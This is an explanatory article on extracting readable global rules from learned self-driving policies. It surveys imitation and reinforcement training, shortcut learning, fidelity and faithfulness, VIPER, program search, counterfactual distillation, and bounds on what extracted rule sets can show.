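# Global rule explanations for learned driving policies: what rules a self-driving model has learned and how to extract them

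## What it means to state the rules a driving model has learned

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that maps what the car senses, and sometimes a planned route, to a manoeuvre, a trajectory or control commands. For about two decades, engineers built driving policies mostly from hand-written rules. A learned policy instead uses a neural network whose behaviour comes from training, so no one has written a rule for what to do at crosswalks. Engineers, regulators and passengers still want to know what the car does there, in the form of a general statement such as "the car stops when a pedestrian is at a crosswalk". Research on global rule explanations tries to extract such statements from a trained network and check whether they are true of it.

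### Driving policies and their training

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, give a compact formal definition. They work at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot. Their policy π takes a history h of camera images and past actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action:

π : h ↦ p(next action | h)

An action here is a pair of numbers, the desired turning curvature and forward acceleration. The definition does not contain the concepts "pedestrian" or "stop". Other policies differ in the details. For example, the small open policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) receives the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route.

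Most policies start with imitation learning. People drive while the car records its sensor data and the driver's actions, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its output is close to what the driver did. KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public driving data for this. The network learns whatever mapping reduces the error, which may not be the rule a driving instructor would teach, and some of those mappings are easy to learn. For example, a network that receives target points tends to steer towards them even when a point lies off the road. If the network receives the car's speed, it tends to hold that speed, because in ordinary driving the current speed largely predicts the future speed. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A learned rule that works on the training data but isn't the one the designers intended is called a shortcut.

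To fix this, KE:SAI withholds both inputs until the network has learned to perceive the scene. Once the target points are added, the training code deletes each of the three with a probability of 91%, which leaves about three-quarters of the samples (0.91 cubed) with none.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. In the standard formulation, which Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set out, the policy acts, the environment moves to a new state and a reward arrives. Training then raises the expected total of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

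R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the designers penalise collisions and reward progress, the resulting policy might stop for people at crosswalks without the crosswalk affecting its decision, since stopping for anybody in the lane would earn the same score. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the now common training sequence, in which a model first learns a competent baseline by imitation and then uses reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

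The systems on the road in late 2026 combine these ingredients in different ways. Tesla's is end-to-end, meaning that one network turns sensor input into driving output. Tesla removed thousands of lines of rule-based code in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Version 15 began reaching early-access users on 21 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), and uses a model with 3 billion parameters to produce its driving actions.

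Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a more layered design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for unusual situations, and a decoder that turns both outputs into predictions and trajectories. Waymo uses large versions of these models to train smaller ones that fit in the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The company told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

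Some models also produce language. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes input from up to seven cameras and returns a trajectory, written reasons for it, and manoeuvre labels such as "yield" or "stop". NVIDIA plans to shrink it to roughly 2 billion parameters for use in cars and run it beside a conventional driving stack, with an arbitration layer to choose between their trajectories, according to Nikkei Business Special's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026).

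### From a sentence to a rule

A rule here is a general statement of the form "in scenes with these properties, the policy does this". The properties are predicates, which are yes-or-no or few-valued descriptions of a scene. Using the predicate "pedestrian at crosswalk" requires deciding whether it covers a person on the kerb with their back to the road, somebody pushing a bicycle, or somebody four metres from the paint. The network received pixels, so a detector, a human labeller or a simulator has to supply the predicate's value for each scene, and a mistake at this step will look like an exception to the rule.

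"Stops" also needs a definition. The policy outputs curvature and acceleration, or a few seconds of trajectory, and someone has to decide which of those outputs count as stopping. A usable version of the crosswalk rule might read: if a person stands within two metres of a crosswalk, and the crosswalk is less than 30 metres ahead, then the planned speed falls below half a metre per second before the line. Many recent policies sample their trajectory from a distribution, so their rules must also state how often the behaviour occurs, for example in 98 of 100 samples.

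Even a carefully worded rule can be about what the car did, what the network computes, or what the traffic code requires, and people often confuse the three.

A record of what a car did may not show what its learned policy does, because other components also control the car. In the field deployment that Goff and colleagues report, the learned policy only steered. A conventional cruise control handled the speed, using radar and a detector for the vehicle ahead. A log of that car stopping is therefore evidence about the cruise control or the human supervisor, not the learned policy. When a Waymo taxi stops at an occupied crosswalk, a bystander can't tell whether the driving model planned the stop or the validation layer rejected its plan to drive through.

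The network computes a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that mapping includes inputs that nobody recorded. A policy could stop at every occupied crosswalk in a test set because the car ahead always stopped first, or because it was continuing a deceleration already under way, which is the speed shortcut again. In both cases, "the policy stops at occupied crosswalks" would describe the test set correctly but still be the wrong rule.

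The traffic code sets out what a car must do, whether or not any car does it. Two terms from *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov et al., 2024) help separate this duty from the rule a model has learned. A decision is justifiable if one can explain why it was good without explaining how the system computed it. A system is traceable if an outside auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. A stop at an occupied crosswalk is justifiable even if a van parked next to the crossing triggered it, but a car that relies on the van may not stop for pedestrians when the van is absent.

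### Local, global, fidelity and faithfulness

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one scene. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) describes an example close to the crosswalk case. Li and colleagues removed a pedestrian from a scene, the model's output changed from "stop" to "go", and they concluded that this pedestrian had caused the stop. A global explanation accounts for how the policy behaves across the scenes it meets. One edited scene is not enough for that, though many well-chosen ones can serve as raw material. Kuznietsov and colleagues add a middle level, the cohort, for explanations that cover a group of cases. By their definitions, a single crosswalk rule is a cohort explanation, and only a whole rulebook would be global. The looser usage, in which any rule that holds across many scenes counts as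 global, is more practical.

One way to get a rulebook is to train a surrogate, a simpler and readable model that copies the policy's outputs. The obvious measure of success is fidelity, the share of decisions on which surrogate and policy agree. For a surrogate g, a policy π and a set of scenes D:

fidelity = (number of scenes in D where g and π give the same output) ÷ (number of scenes in D)

A surrogate's fidelity depends on D, the set of scenes used to measure it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes contain a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the policy stops only in those 100. The surrogate "never stop" then has a fidelity of 99% on the full set and zero on the crosswalk scenes. A fidelity figure therefore means very little without the set of scenes it was measured on.

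An explanation is faithful if it identifies what causes the policy's output, not just something correlated with it. High fidelity doesn't guarantee this. If every pedestrian in D crosses at a traffic light, a surrogate that uses only the light and one that uses only the pedestrian may have equal fidelity, but at most one identifies the cause correctly. Terminology varies in the literature, and Zablocki and colleagues use "fidelity" for what is called faithfulness here.

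A separate model of about 1 billion parameters generates Tesla's latest display, the "Reality View" in FSD version 15, using the same visual features as the larger driving model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026). Tesla advertises the display as a way to see what the software is planning. A pedestrian on the screen suggests that the shared features carry information about the pedestrian, but it doesn't show whether the driving model used that information.

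### Open and closed loop

The source of the scenes also matters. In open-loop testing, the policy runs on recorded scenes, which its actions can't change. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay in which the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In closed-loop testing, on a road or in a simulator, each action affects what the policy sees next.

Suppose a human driver braked for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. An open-loop replay of the recording shows the car slowing down whatever the policy outputs, so a policy that merely continues the current trend in speed will appear to obey the crosswalk rule. In closed loop, where the policy's outputs control the car, the same policy keeps driving because no human has started to brake.

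Measurements on steering suggest that the gap can be large. Goff and colleagues trained one policy purely on recordings and two others inside simulators built from real driving data. The recordings-only policy had the lowest trajectory error on held-out recordings, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But in a closed-loop simulator, it passed only 5 of 24 tests of settling into its lane and 8 of 20 lane changes, while the other two passed all 24 lane tests, and 20 and 19 of the lane changes. None of these tests involved a pedestrian, but they show that the policy that does best on recorded scenes can do worst when its own actions affect what happens next. A rule extracted from open-loop behaviour may likewise fail to describe how the policy drives in closed loop.

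### Who wants the rules, and why so few existed

Zablocki and colleagues group the people who want such rules roughly by purpose. Passengers and other citizens need grounds for trust, and too much detail can make them anxious. Designers and certification bodies look for failure modes and need to know whether any occur in conditions where the car is supposed to be safe. The exceptions to the crosswalk rule matter more to them than the rule itself. Courts, regulators and insurers deal with liability. They usually start with one decision in one accident, but a lawsuit could also require a global account, such as the training data or the general logic of the system.

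Few global explanations of driving models existed in July 2022, when Zablocki and colleagues revised their survey. The survey divides global explanations into two families. Model translation trains a readable model to mimic the network across the whole data distribution, while the study of representations examines what the network's internal units and layers encode. Zablocki and colleagues knew of no work that had used model translation to interpret the rules of a neural driving system. For representations they found one example, a 2018 study by Tian and colleagues. It measured what share of a network's neurons a set of test images activates, and used that measure to search for rain, fog and camera changes that made the network err. The study found many errors but did not produce explicit rules.

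They left it blank for two reasons. Decision trees and rule systems have a lower capacity than deep networks, so the translated model will disagree with the original somewhere. The translation methods had also developed around classification, where the output is one label from a list, but a driving network usually produces something else.

The capacity argument is strong against a surrogate meant to represent the entire network, but weaker against a single rule, which only has to hold in the scenes it mentions. The classification problem has eased somewhat now that models like Alpamayo 2 Super output manoeuvre labels themselves, but the labels are quite noisy. On 94,000 internal clips, NVIDIA reports an overlap score of about 62 out of 100 for longitudinal manoeuvres, which include stopping. Another difficulty, which the survey raises in other sections, looks at least as serious. Camera images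 contain no explicit concepts, so a decision tree has nothing readable to branch on until someone supplies the predicates.

Later reviews found little change for end-to-end networks. Atakishiyev and colleagues still list model translation as "Not available" in 2024, though they took part of their classification from earlier work, so this may not reflect a fresh search. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched systematically in September 2023 and kept 84 publications. Both end-to-end systems in their surrogate category explain only single decisions. But their review also includes a decision tree that Schmidt and colleagues trained to copy a reinforcement-learning policy and evaluated only on lane changes, and a tree by Omeiza and colleagues that explains motion planning from scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and their relations. Translation had therefore started with systems whose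 inputs already described the scene in readable terms, so nobody had to extract "pedestrian at crosswalk" from pixels first.

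## Translating a driving network into trees, rules and programs

Readable copies of a network are often decision trees. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, such as "gap to the car ahead below 30 metres", and each leaf gives an action. Every path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a tree with 100 leaves is a list of 100 rules, and exactly one of them applies to any scene. Another option is a short program, which can also do arithmetic and use earlier sensor readings, so it suits steering better than a list of thresholds.

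In both cases, the inputs must be named quantities. The driving studies below meet this requirement by working in simulators, which can supply positions, speeds and distances directly.

### Plain imitation

The simplest method is to let the network drive, record its inputs and action at every step, and fit a tree to the recorded pairs. The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every input and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each resulting group until the tree reaches a size limit. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree to 100,000 pairs for each agent in a team, with 50 inputs per pair, and measures fidelity on another 20,000.

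The recorded states all come from the network's own driving. If the network keeps the car near the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no scene with the car half a metre from the kerb. The tree will make small errors that the network doesn't make, and these take the car into scenes that the tree's training data didn't cover. The tree's output there is more or less arbitrary, so the next error is likely to be larger. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) describe this problem, known in statistics as covariate shift, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*. Testing the tree on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem, because they come from the same drives as the training pairs.

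One simple remedy is to add random noise to the network's actions while recording, as Al-Tamari and Kadour did with a simulated pendulum. The noise pushes the system towards failure, so the recordings show how the network recovers.

A more thorough remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011. The copy drives, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reached. These state-action pairs are added to the training data, a new copy trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses DAgger to turn an agent into a tree before extracting a description of its behaviour.

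### VIPER: weighting the mistakes that matter

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some wrong actions cost a second of travel time and others cause a crash. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER. They wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of a tree far more easily than of a network. Each round of VIPER has five steps:

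1. Let the current tree drive and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network drives instead.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from this pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the best of all the trees. The weight of a state s is

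w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the car takes action a in state s and the network drives from then on. V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own choice of action. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong action in that state could reduce the expected total future reward.

In a made-up example of the loop, a network controls a car's speed with two actions, "brake" and "hold speed". Its inputs are the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, which is how fast that gap is shrinking. Scenes 1 to 6 come from a drive with the network in control.

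| Scene | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | hold | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | hold | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | hold | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | hold | 1 |
| 5 | 45 | 8 | brake | 20 |
| 6 | 35 | 6 | brake | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | 3 | brake | 40 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | brake | 90 |

In the first six scenes, the network holds at closing speeds of 3 m/s and below and brakes at 6 m/s and above. No single gap threshold separates the two actions. CART puts the closing-speed threshold halfway between 3 and 6 m/s, which gives the rule "if the closing speed is above 4.5 m/s, brake; otherwise hold". The rule's fidelity on the six scenes is 100%.

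Now the tree drives. It holds speed in scene 2, as the network did, and then goes on holding while the gap shrinks by three metres every second. After ten seconds the car is in scene 7, and about three seconds later it is in scene 8. The network would have braked on the way, so its own driving would never have led to scene 8. Once the network has labelled both new scenes "brake", the old rule is wrong about each of them. CART now splits first at a closing speed of 2.5 m/s. Above that speed, only scene 2 still has the label "hold", and a gap threshold of 47.5 metres separates it from the rest. The new rule is:

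If the closing speed is above 2.5 m/s and the gap is below 47.5 m, brake. Otherwise, hold speed.

This rule also has a fidelity of 100%, but its thresholds may be inaccurate. The 47.5-metre threshold is the midpoint between the distances in scenes 5 and 2. For a car closing at 3 m/s, the data show only that the network starts to brake between 50 and 20 metres. Another round might correct this, since the new tree would brake at 47 metres and the network might label that scene "hold".

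The weights made no difference here because two splits were enough to fit all eight scenes. They matter when the tree is too small to fit every scene. Suppose the pool also contained 1,000 scenes in which braking and holding were almost equally good, each with a weight of 0.01. Their combined weight would be 10, against 90 for scene 8 alone, so a small tree's few splits would go toward avoiding a collision with the car ahead.

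### What the weights leave out

Bastani and colleagues found that weighting made trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20 out of 21, so getting the last point required a tree six times as large. The tests did not include driving. The Pong network worked from images, while the tree received a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, so the naming problem was already solved.

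There is some theory behind the weights. If T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the average weighted error during training, the weighted version of DAgger on which VIPER builds satisfies

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the network + Tε + a small remainder.

The bound for ordinary DAgger uses the unweighted error and multiplies Tε by the most reward that one wrong action can lose. That factor would be large in driving, because one wrong action can end the trip. But the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER even though it uses the same idea.

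The bound is also on performance rather than on agreement with the original policy. Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show how far the two can differ. An agent following the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end, for a reward of T. "Always go left" matches this policy in all but one of T steps, but misses the turn and earns nothing. "Always go right" differs in almost every step, but reaches another exit and earns nearly T. VIPER's weights favour "always go right", which suits somebody who wants a good controller but not somebody who wants to know what the original policy does.

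This matters for auditing a car. If a network has a harmless habit, such as slowing slightly beside parked vans, VIPER will give those scenes small weights and the tree may omit the habit. But that habit could be the only visible sign of a shortcut that becomes dangerous elsewhere. The weights also usually come from the network's estimates of future reward, so if those estimates understate the danger of a scene, VIPER will give that scene too little weight. Where no such estimates exist, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the network's action probabilities. A state then gets a large weight if the network gives some action a tiny probability, whether or not that action is dangerous.

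VIPER also needs a network that it can query in new states. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, call this the main drawback of such methods. They instead fit a simple policy, such as a linear one, to a fixed set of recordings, giving more weight to actions with a large effect on reward. They tested this on control tasks and financial trading. An accident investigator who has only the logs would need a method of this kind, whereas a carmaker can run its own network on any simulated scene. But fixed recordings cover only the states that the network reached, so the original problem of drift remains.

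### Program search in a racing simulator

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) translated a driving network into a program. The experiments used the practice mode of TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, where the policy receives 29 sensor readings and controls steering and acceleration.

The space of all programs is too large to search, so the researchers first wrote a template, called a sketch, that permits programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller, which is standard in control engineering, compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three weighted terms: one for the current error, one for the error accumulated over recent readings, and one for how fast the reading is changing. The template leaves open which sensors to use, the targets and weights, and when to switch.

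The search begins with a network trained by reinforcement learning, which drives one lap while the computer records sensor readings and actions. The algorithm then generates a pool of programs that imitate these actions and starts from the one with the highest reward. In each round, it lists programs similar in structure to the current one, tunes their coefficients and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. That program drives a lap, the network labels the states the program reached with its own actions, and the algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the data, much as in DAgger. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

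For the Aalborg track, the search found this steering rule, where p is the car's sideways position and zero is the centre line:

steering = 0.97 × (0 − p now) + 0.05 × (sum of 0 − p over the last five readings) + 49.98 × (previous p − p now)

If the car stays at p = 0.10, the first two terms give −0.097 and −0.025, a gentle correction towards the centre. If it has just drifted there from 0.09, the third term adds about −0.50, roughly four times their sum. The program therefore steers mainly against sideways drift and only weakly towards the middle of the road. The acceleration rule sets a target engine speed of 0.44, on the simulator's scale, when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Neither rule has a term for the shape of the road ahead.

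The program drives more slowly than the network. It averaged 1:01.56 per lap on the easier training track, CG-Speedway-1, against the network's 0:54.27, and 2:38.87 on Aalborg against 1:49.66. Verma and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the step that labels the states the program itself reaches, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a lap on either track, which is direct evidence from a driving task that plain imitation breaks down. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that took 2:07.09 on the easier track but none that could finish a lap on Aalborg.

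On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished every race and the network crashed every time, after between 1,608 and 3,232 metres. Verma and colleagues took this as a sign that programs transfer better to new tracks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program simply drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the easier training track, 76% also finished one of its two test tracks and 69% finished the other. All four networks that learned Aalborg, the harder training track, finished both of its test tracks. The gap between the program and the network was therefore largely due to speed, and a network trained to drive more cautiously could close most of it.

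Under either reading, the transfer result counts against using the program to explain the network. On those four tracks, the program stayed on the road and the network didn't, so a reader who used the program to predict the network's behavior would have been wrong. The two also differ on the training track, CG-Speedway-1, where the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues don't report how often the two agree. They explain that the network only guides the search, which aims to find a program with a high reward.

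In their 2022 survey of vision-based driving, Zablocki and colleagues knew of no case where model translation had been used to interpret a neural driving system. The TORCS work does not contradict this for camera-based networks, because its network read numerical sensors, and Verma and colleagues wanted to replace the network rather than interpret it. The survey's remark is too strong for driving in general, however, because by 2018 a search guided by a driving network had produced readable steering rules.

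### Highway rules from counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to translating a network that works from images. Its policies drive on a simulated multi-lane highway and through a roundabout. Each policy receives four successive bird's-eye images and chooses one of five actions: change lanes left, change lanes right, speed up, slow down, or keep the current speed.

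They reach rules in several stages. A small student network first learns to copy the original from an object list, which gives the position and velocity of each vehicle. On the highway, the students earned between 92% and 102% of the original policies' reward. Next comes a search for counterfactuals, which are minimally changed scenes in which the student's action switches to a chosen alternative. The search minimises

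λ × (student's output − desired output)² + distance between the original and the changed scene,

and λ sets how much a successful switch counts against a small change. The changed object list then goes back into the simulator, which draws it as an image for the original network. A counterfactual counts as valid only if the original network's action also changes, and changes to the same action as the student's. Between 87% and 97% of the highway counterfactuals passed this check, and between 61% and 87% of those in the roundabout.

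Samadi and colleagues convert the counterfactual scenes into times to collision with the vehicles to the left, ahead and to the right, and fit a decision tree to them. Counterfactuals suit this task because they are built to lie close to the point where the policy's decision changes. A policy in ordinary traffic may rarely come near that point, so ordinary recordings are of little use for locating the thresholds. Counterfactuals also make it possible to compare policies. One of the three highway policies changed lanes only when the time to collision ahead was extremely small, while another kept a larger margin.

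They print two rules for one of the highway policies, with thresholds that are presumably in seconds:

| | Left | Ahead | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | below 7.34 | below 5.96 | below 9.64 | change lane to the right |
| Rule 2 | below 10.48 | below 4.23 | below 3.5 | change lane to the left |

These rules can't both be complete. A scene with times of 5 on the left, 3 ahead and 2 on the right satisfies every condition of both, so the policy should move right and left at once. A decision tree can't produce that conflict, because each scene ends in exactly one leaf, so the printed rules must omit some of the tree's conditions. A plausible guess is that Rule 1 also required a time above 3.5 on the right, in which case both rules would amount to "move to the side with more room". Samadi and colleagues do say that the rules are considerably simplified.

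They also omit the size of the tree, the rules for the other three actions, the share of scenes that each rule covers, and how often the tree agrees with the original network. The 97% validity for this policy measures how often the student agrees with the original on counterfactual scenes, and the tree is a copy of the student. If the tree disagreed with the student in another 10% of scenes, its agreement with the original could be as low as 87%. A good result on counterfactual scenes also wouldn't establish how well the tree does in ordinary traffic, which looks quite different. Without these numbers, the two rules are best treated as hypotheses about the policy.

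### How large the copies get and how well they agree

Recent studies from other domains report more of these figures. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) copied a network that reconnects lines in a simulated power grid. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) copied networks that play Atari video games. SILVER fits simple models to scenes near the boundaries between actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) made trees for standard control tasks, including the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that Bastani and colleagues had also used. A dash in the table marks a study that judged the copy by its performance and gave no agreement rate.

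| Study and task | Readable copy | Agreement | Copy's performance against the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Pong | tree, 769 nodes | – | 21 against 21 points |
| Bastani and colleagues, half-cheetah | tree, 9,757 nodes | – | 4,014 against 4,189 |
| Verma and colleagues, Aalborg track | two short formulas | – | 2:38.87 against 1:49.66 per lap |
| Ringer and Tokic, half-cheetah | tree, at most 1,024 leaves | – | 5,023 against 8,898 |
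| Dmitruka and Freivalds, power grid | tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 59 against 37 of 100 episodes completed |
| Qian and Zhao, Ms. Pac-Man | logistic regression | 82.9% | worse |
| Qian and Zhao, Road Runner | tree | 54.7% | better |

Trees become harder to read as tasks get harder. The trees in the multi-agent study had about 1,800 internal nodes each at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the conditions that led a large VIPER tree to an action, but no person could work through such a tree unaided. Pruning helps in simple cases. Ringer and Tokic cut a tree that balances a pole on a cart down to six leaves without loss. For a simulated moon lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the network's reward, one with 126 leaves 62%, and one with 32 leaves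 78%. Results vary so much between runs that the rise from 126 leaves to 32 may be noise. Ringer and Tokic's best pruning method accepts a cut if the reward holds up, even if the smaller tree no longer does what the network did.

The last three rows of the table show that a policy's agreement with the original network does not determine how well it performs. Qian and Zhao's logistic regression chose the same action as the Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states but still played badly, presumably because the other 17% included states that mattered. Their Road Runner tree matched its network in only 54.7% of states, yet outscored it. A readable policy that drives as safely as the original may therefore choose different actions in almost half of all scenes.

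Dmitruka and Freivalds measured the power-grid figure of 78.3% only on states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, a sensible choice that stops thousands of uneventful states from inflating the number. But a single leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes the same switching action, so the natural baseline is to prescribe this action everywhere. The tree's action was among the network's three most probable ones in 99.9% of states. That is impressive with 219 possible actions, but it would mean little for a driving policy with five manoeuvres, since the top three could easily include both "faster" and "slower".

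In the same study, Dmitruka and Freivalds also shuffled the values of one input at a time across states and measured how much this disturbed each policy. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mostly on which elements were connected to which busbar. The tree made many of the same decisions as the network but was not faithful to how the network made them, so its rules give the wrong causes for those decisions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that such rules could generalise poorly if the same connections appear with different electrical loads.

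Steering and acceleration are continuous, but a tree with a constant output at each leaf can produce only as many values as it has leaves. On Al-Tamari and Kadour's pendulum, a tree of depth 7 kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, but by rapidly switching the direction of the force, whereas the network applied smooth corrections. (They report a swing of about 0.5 radians for the tree, which can't be right, because an episode fails at 0.21.) A rule such as "brakes at 30 metres" may likewise hide that the network eases off gradually from 60 metres.

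The other difficulty is camera input. Qian and Zhao used a network to compress game images into 16 numbers, which became the inputs to their trees. The top node of one tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The test is easy to apply, but nobody can say what it means, which Qian and Zhao list among their limitations. A tree built on a driving network's internal features would have the same problem until someone worked out what those features represent.

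### Policies that are readable from the start

Training a readable model from the start avoids these losses in translation. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained trees directly by reinforcement learning. Ordinary trees don't suit this kind of training, which adjusts parameters in small steps, because slightly shifting a hard threshold usually changes no decision. Their interpretable continuous control trees have a tree-like form that gradient methods can optimise. Across six test domains, the trees matched or outperformed the baselines, by up to 33% in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. Paleja and colleagues also demonstrated them with 14 small robot cars.

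Fidelity is no longer an issue because the tree is the policy, so its rules are exactly what the car does. An extended version of the work, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), notes that harder environments may need larger trees, which are more difficult for users to read, and that an output such as a steering angle may mean little to a passenger without further processing.

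Readable policies did less well when Rajabpour and colleagues tested programs for leaving a parking space between two cars. Each program is a set of modes with simple conditions for switching between them, such as "drive forward and left until the car in front is within 0.30, then reverse to the right". In training conditions, the programs succeeded in 26% of attempts and neural networks in 86%. With tighter spaces, the rates were 16% and 18%, though two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did. The search for a good program often fails, but when it succeeds, the program may generalise more consistently than a network.

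Perception is a larger obstacle for road vehicles. A tree that tests "pedestrian ahead" needs a pedestrian detector, which in a camera-based car will be a neural network. The rule would then describe exactly how the car responds to a detection, but not what triggers one. An engineer could still tell whether a failure to stop came from the detector or from the rule.

Training a readable policy also does not explain an existing network. The two policies may earn the same reward and still decide differently, as the power-grid and Atari results show. Rules fitted directly to recordings of human drivers do not explain a network either. They describe the drivers, and a network trained on the same recordings could have learned the speed shortcut instead.

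## What can be proved about an extracted rule set

Fidelity is measured by testing a rule set on a finite number of scenes. Other facts about a rule set can be proved with arithmetic or logic, however the rules were extracted. Some of these facts limit how well any rule set can describe a driving network. Logic can also show that a tree or program obeys a stated rule in infinitely many situations, which no test can do. But such a proof covers only the tree or program and doesn't automatically hold for the network.

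### Missing predicates limit fidelity

A deterministic rule set gives the same action to any two scenes with the same predicate values, even if the network brakes in one and drives on in the other. The best possible rule for a group of such scenes gives the network's most common action in that group. Averaging over all scenes s gives an upper limit:

fidelity ≤ average of max P(network takes action a | predicates of s), with the maximum taken over all actions a.

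Suppose the predicates include "junction ahead" and "vehicle ahead" but not the colour of the traffic light. In 10% of scenes, the car approaches a light with no vehicle in front. The light is green in 60% of those scenes, and the network drives on at green and stops at red. In all other scenes, the predicates determine what the network does. The limit is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. A rule set that reaches this limit predicts that the car drives on whenever it approaches a light with no vehicle in front, even if the light is red.

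More data or a larger tree can't raise this limit, but adding the light's colour as a predicate raises it to 100%. A predicate that correlates with the colour also helps. For example, if cross traffic is moving in three-quarters of the red scenes and in none of the green ones, adding "cross traffic moving" raises the limit to 99%. The resulting rule isn't faithful, because this network responds only to the light, and a car following the rule would still drive through a quarter of the red lights.

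*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* shows how much the inputs matter in practice. Trees trained to copy networks that steer a team of simulated drones matched 78.2% of the networks' decisions when given only the raw observations. Adding spatial features raised this to 89.4%, adding features of the drones' messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task raised it to 97.9%. Part of the gain probably has nothing to do with the limit. For example, the distance to the boundary can be calculated from the drone's position, which was already an input, but a tree needs many splits to reconstruct it.

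Each new predicate also makes the rules longer. With 20 yes-or-no predicates, a complete table of rules could have more than a million rows.

### What a test without disagreements shows

If a rule set and a network agree on all n test scenes, then with 95% confidence their true disagreement rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 scenes, that is about 0.03%. The bound follows because, if the true disagreement rate is q, the probability of n agreements is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

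The scenes must be sampled independently from the driving the claim covers. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, but two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so the hour contains far fewer than 36,000 independent tests.

At the same rate of ten decisions a second, a fidelity of 99% means one disagreement every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. Many of these could be harmless, such as braking a tenth of a second later than the network, but the fidelity figure doesn't show how many are.

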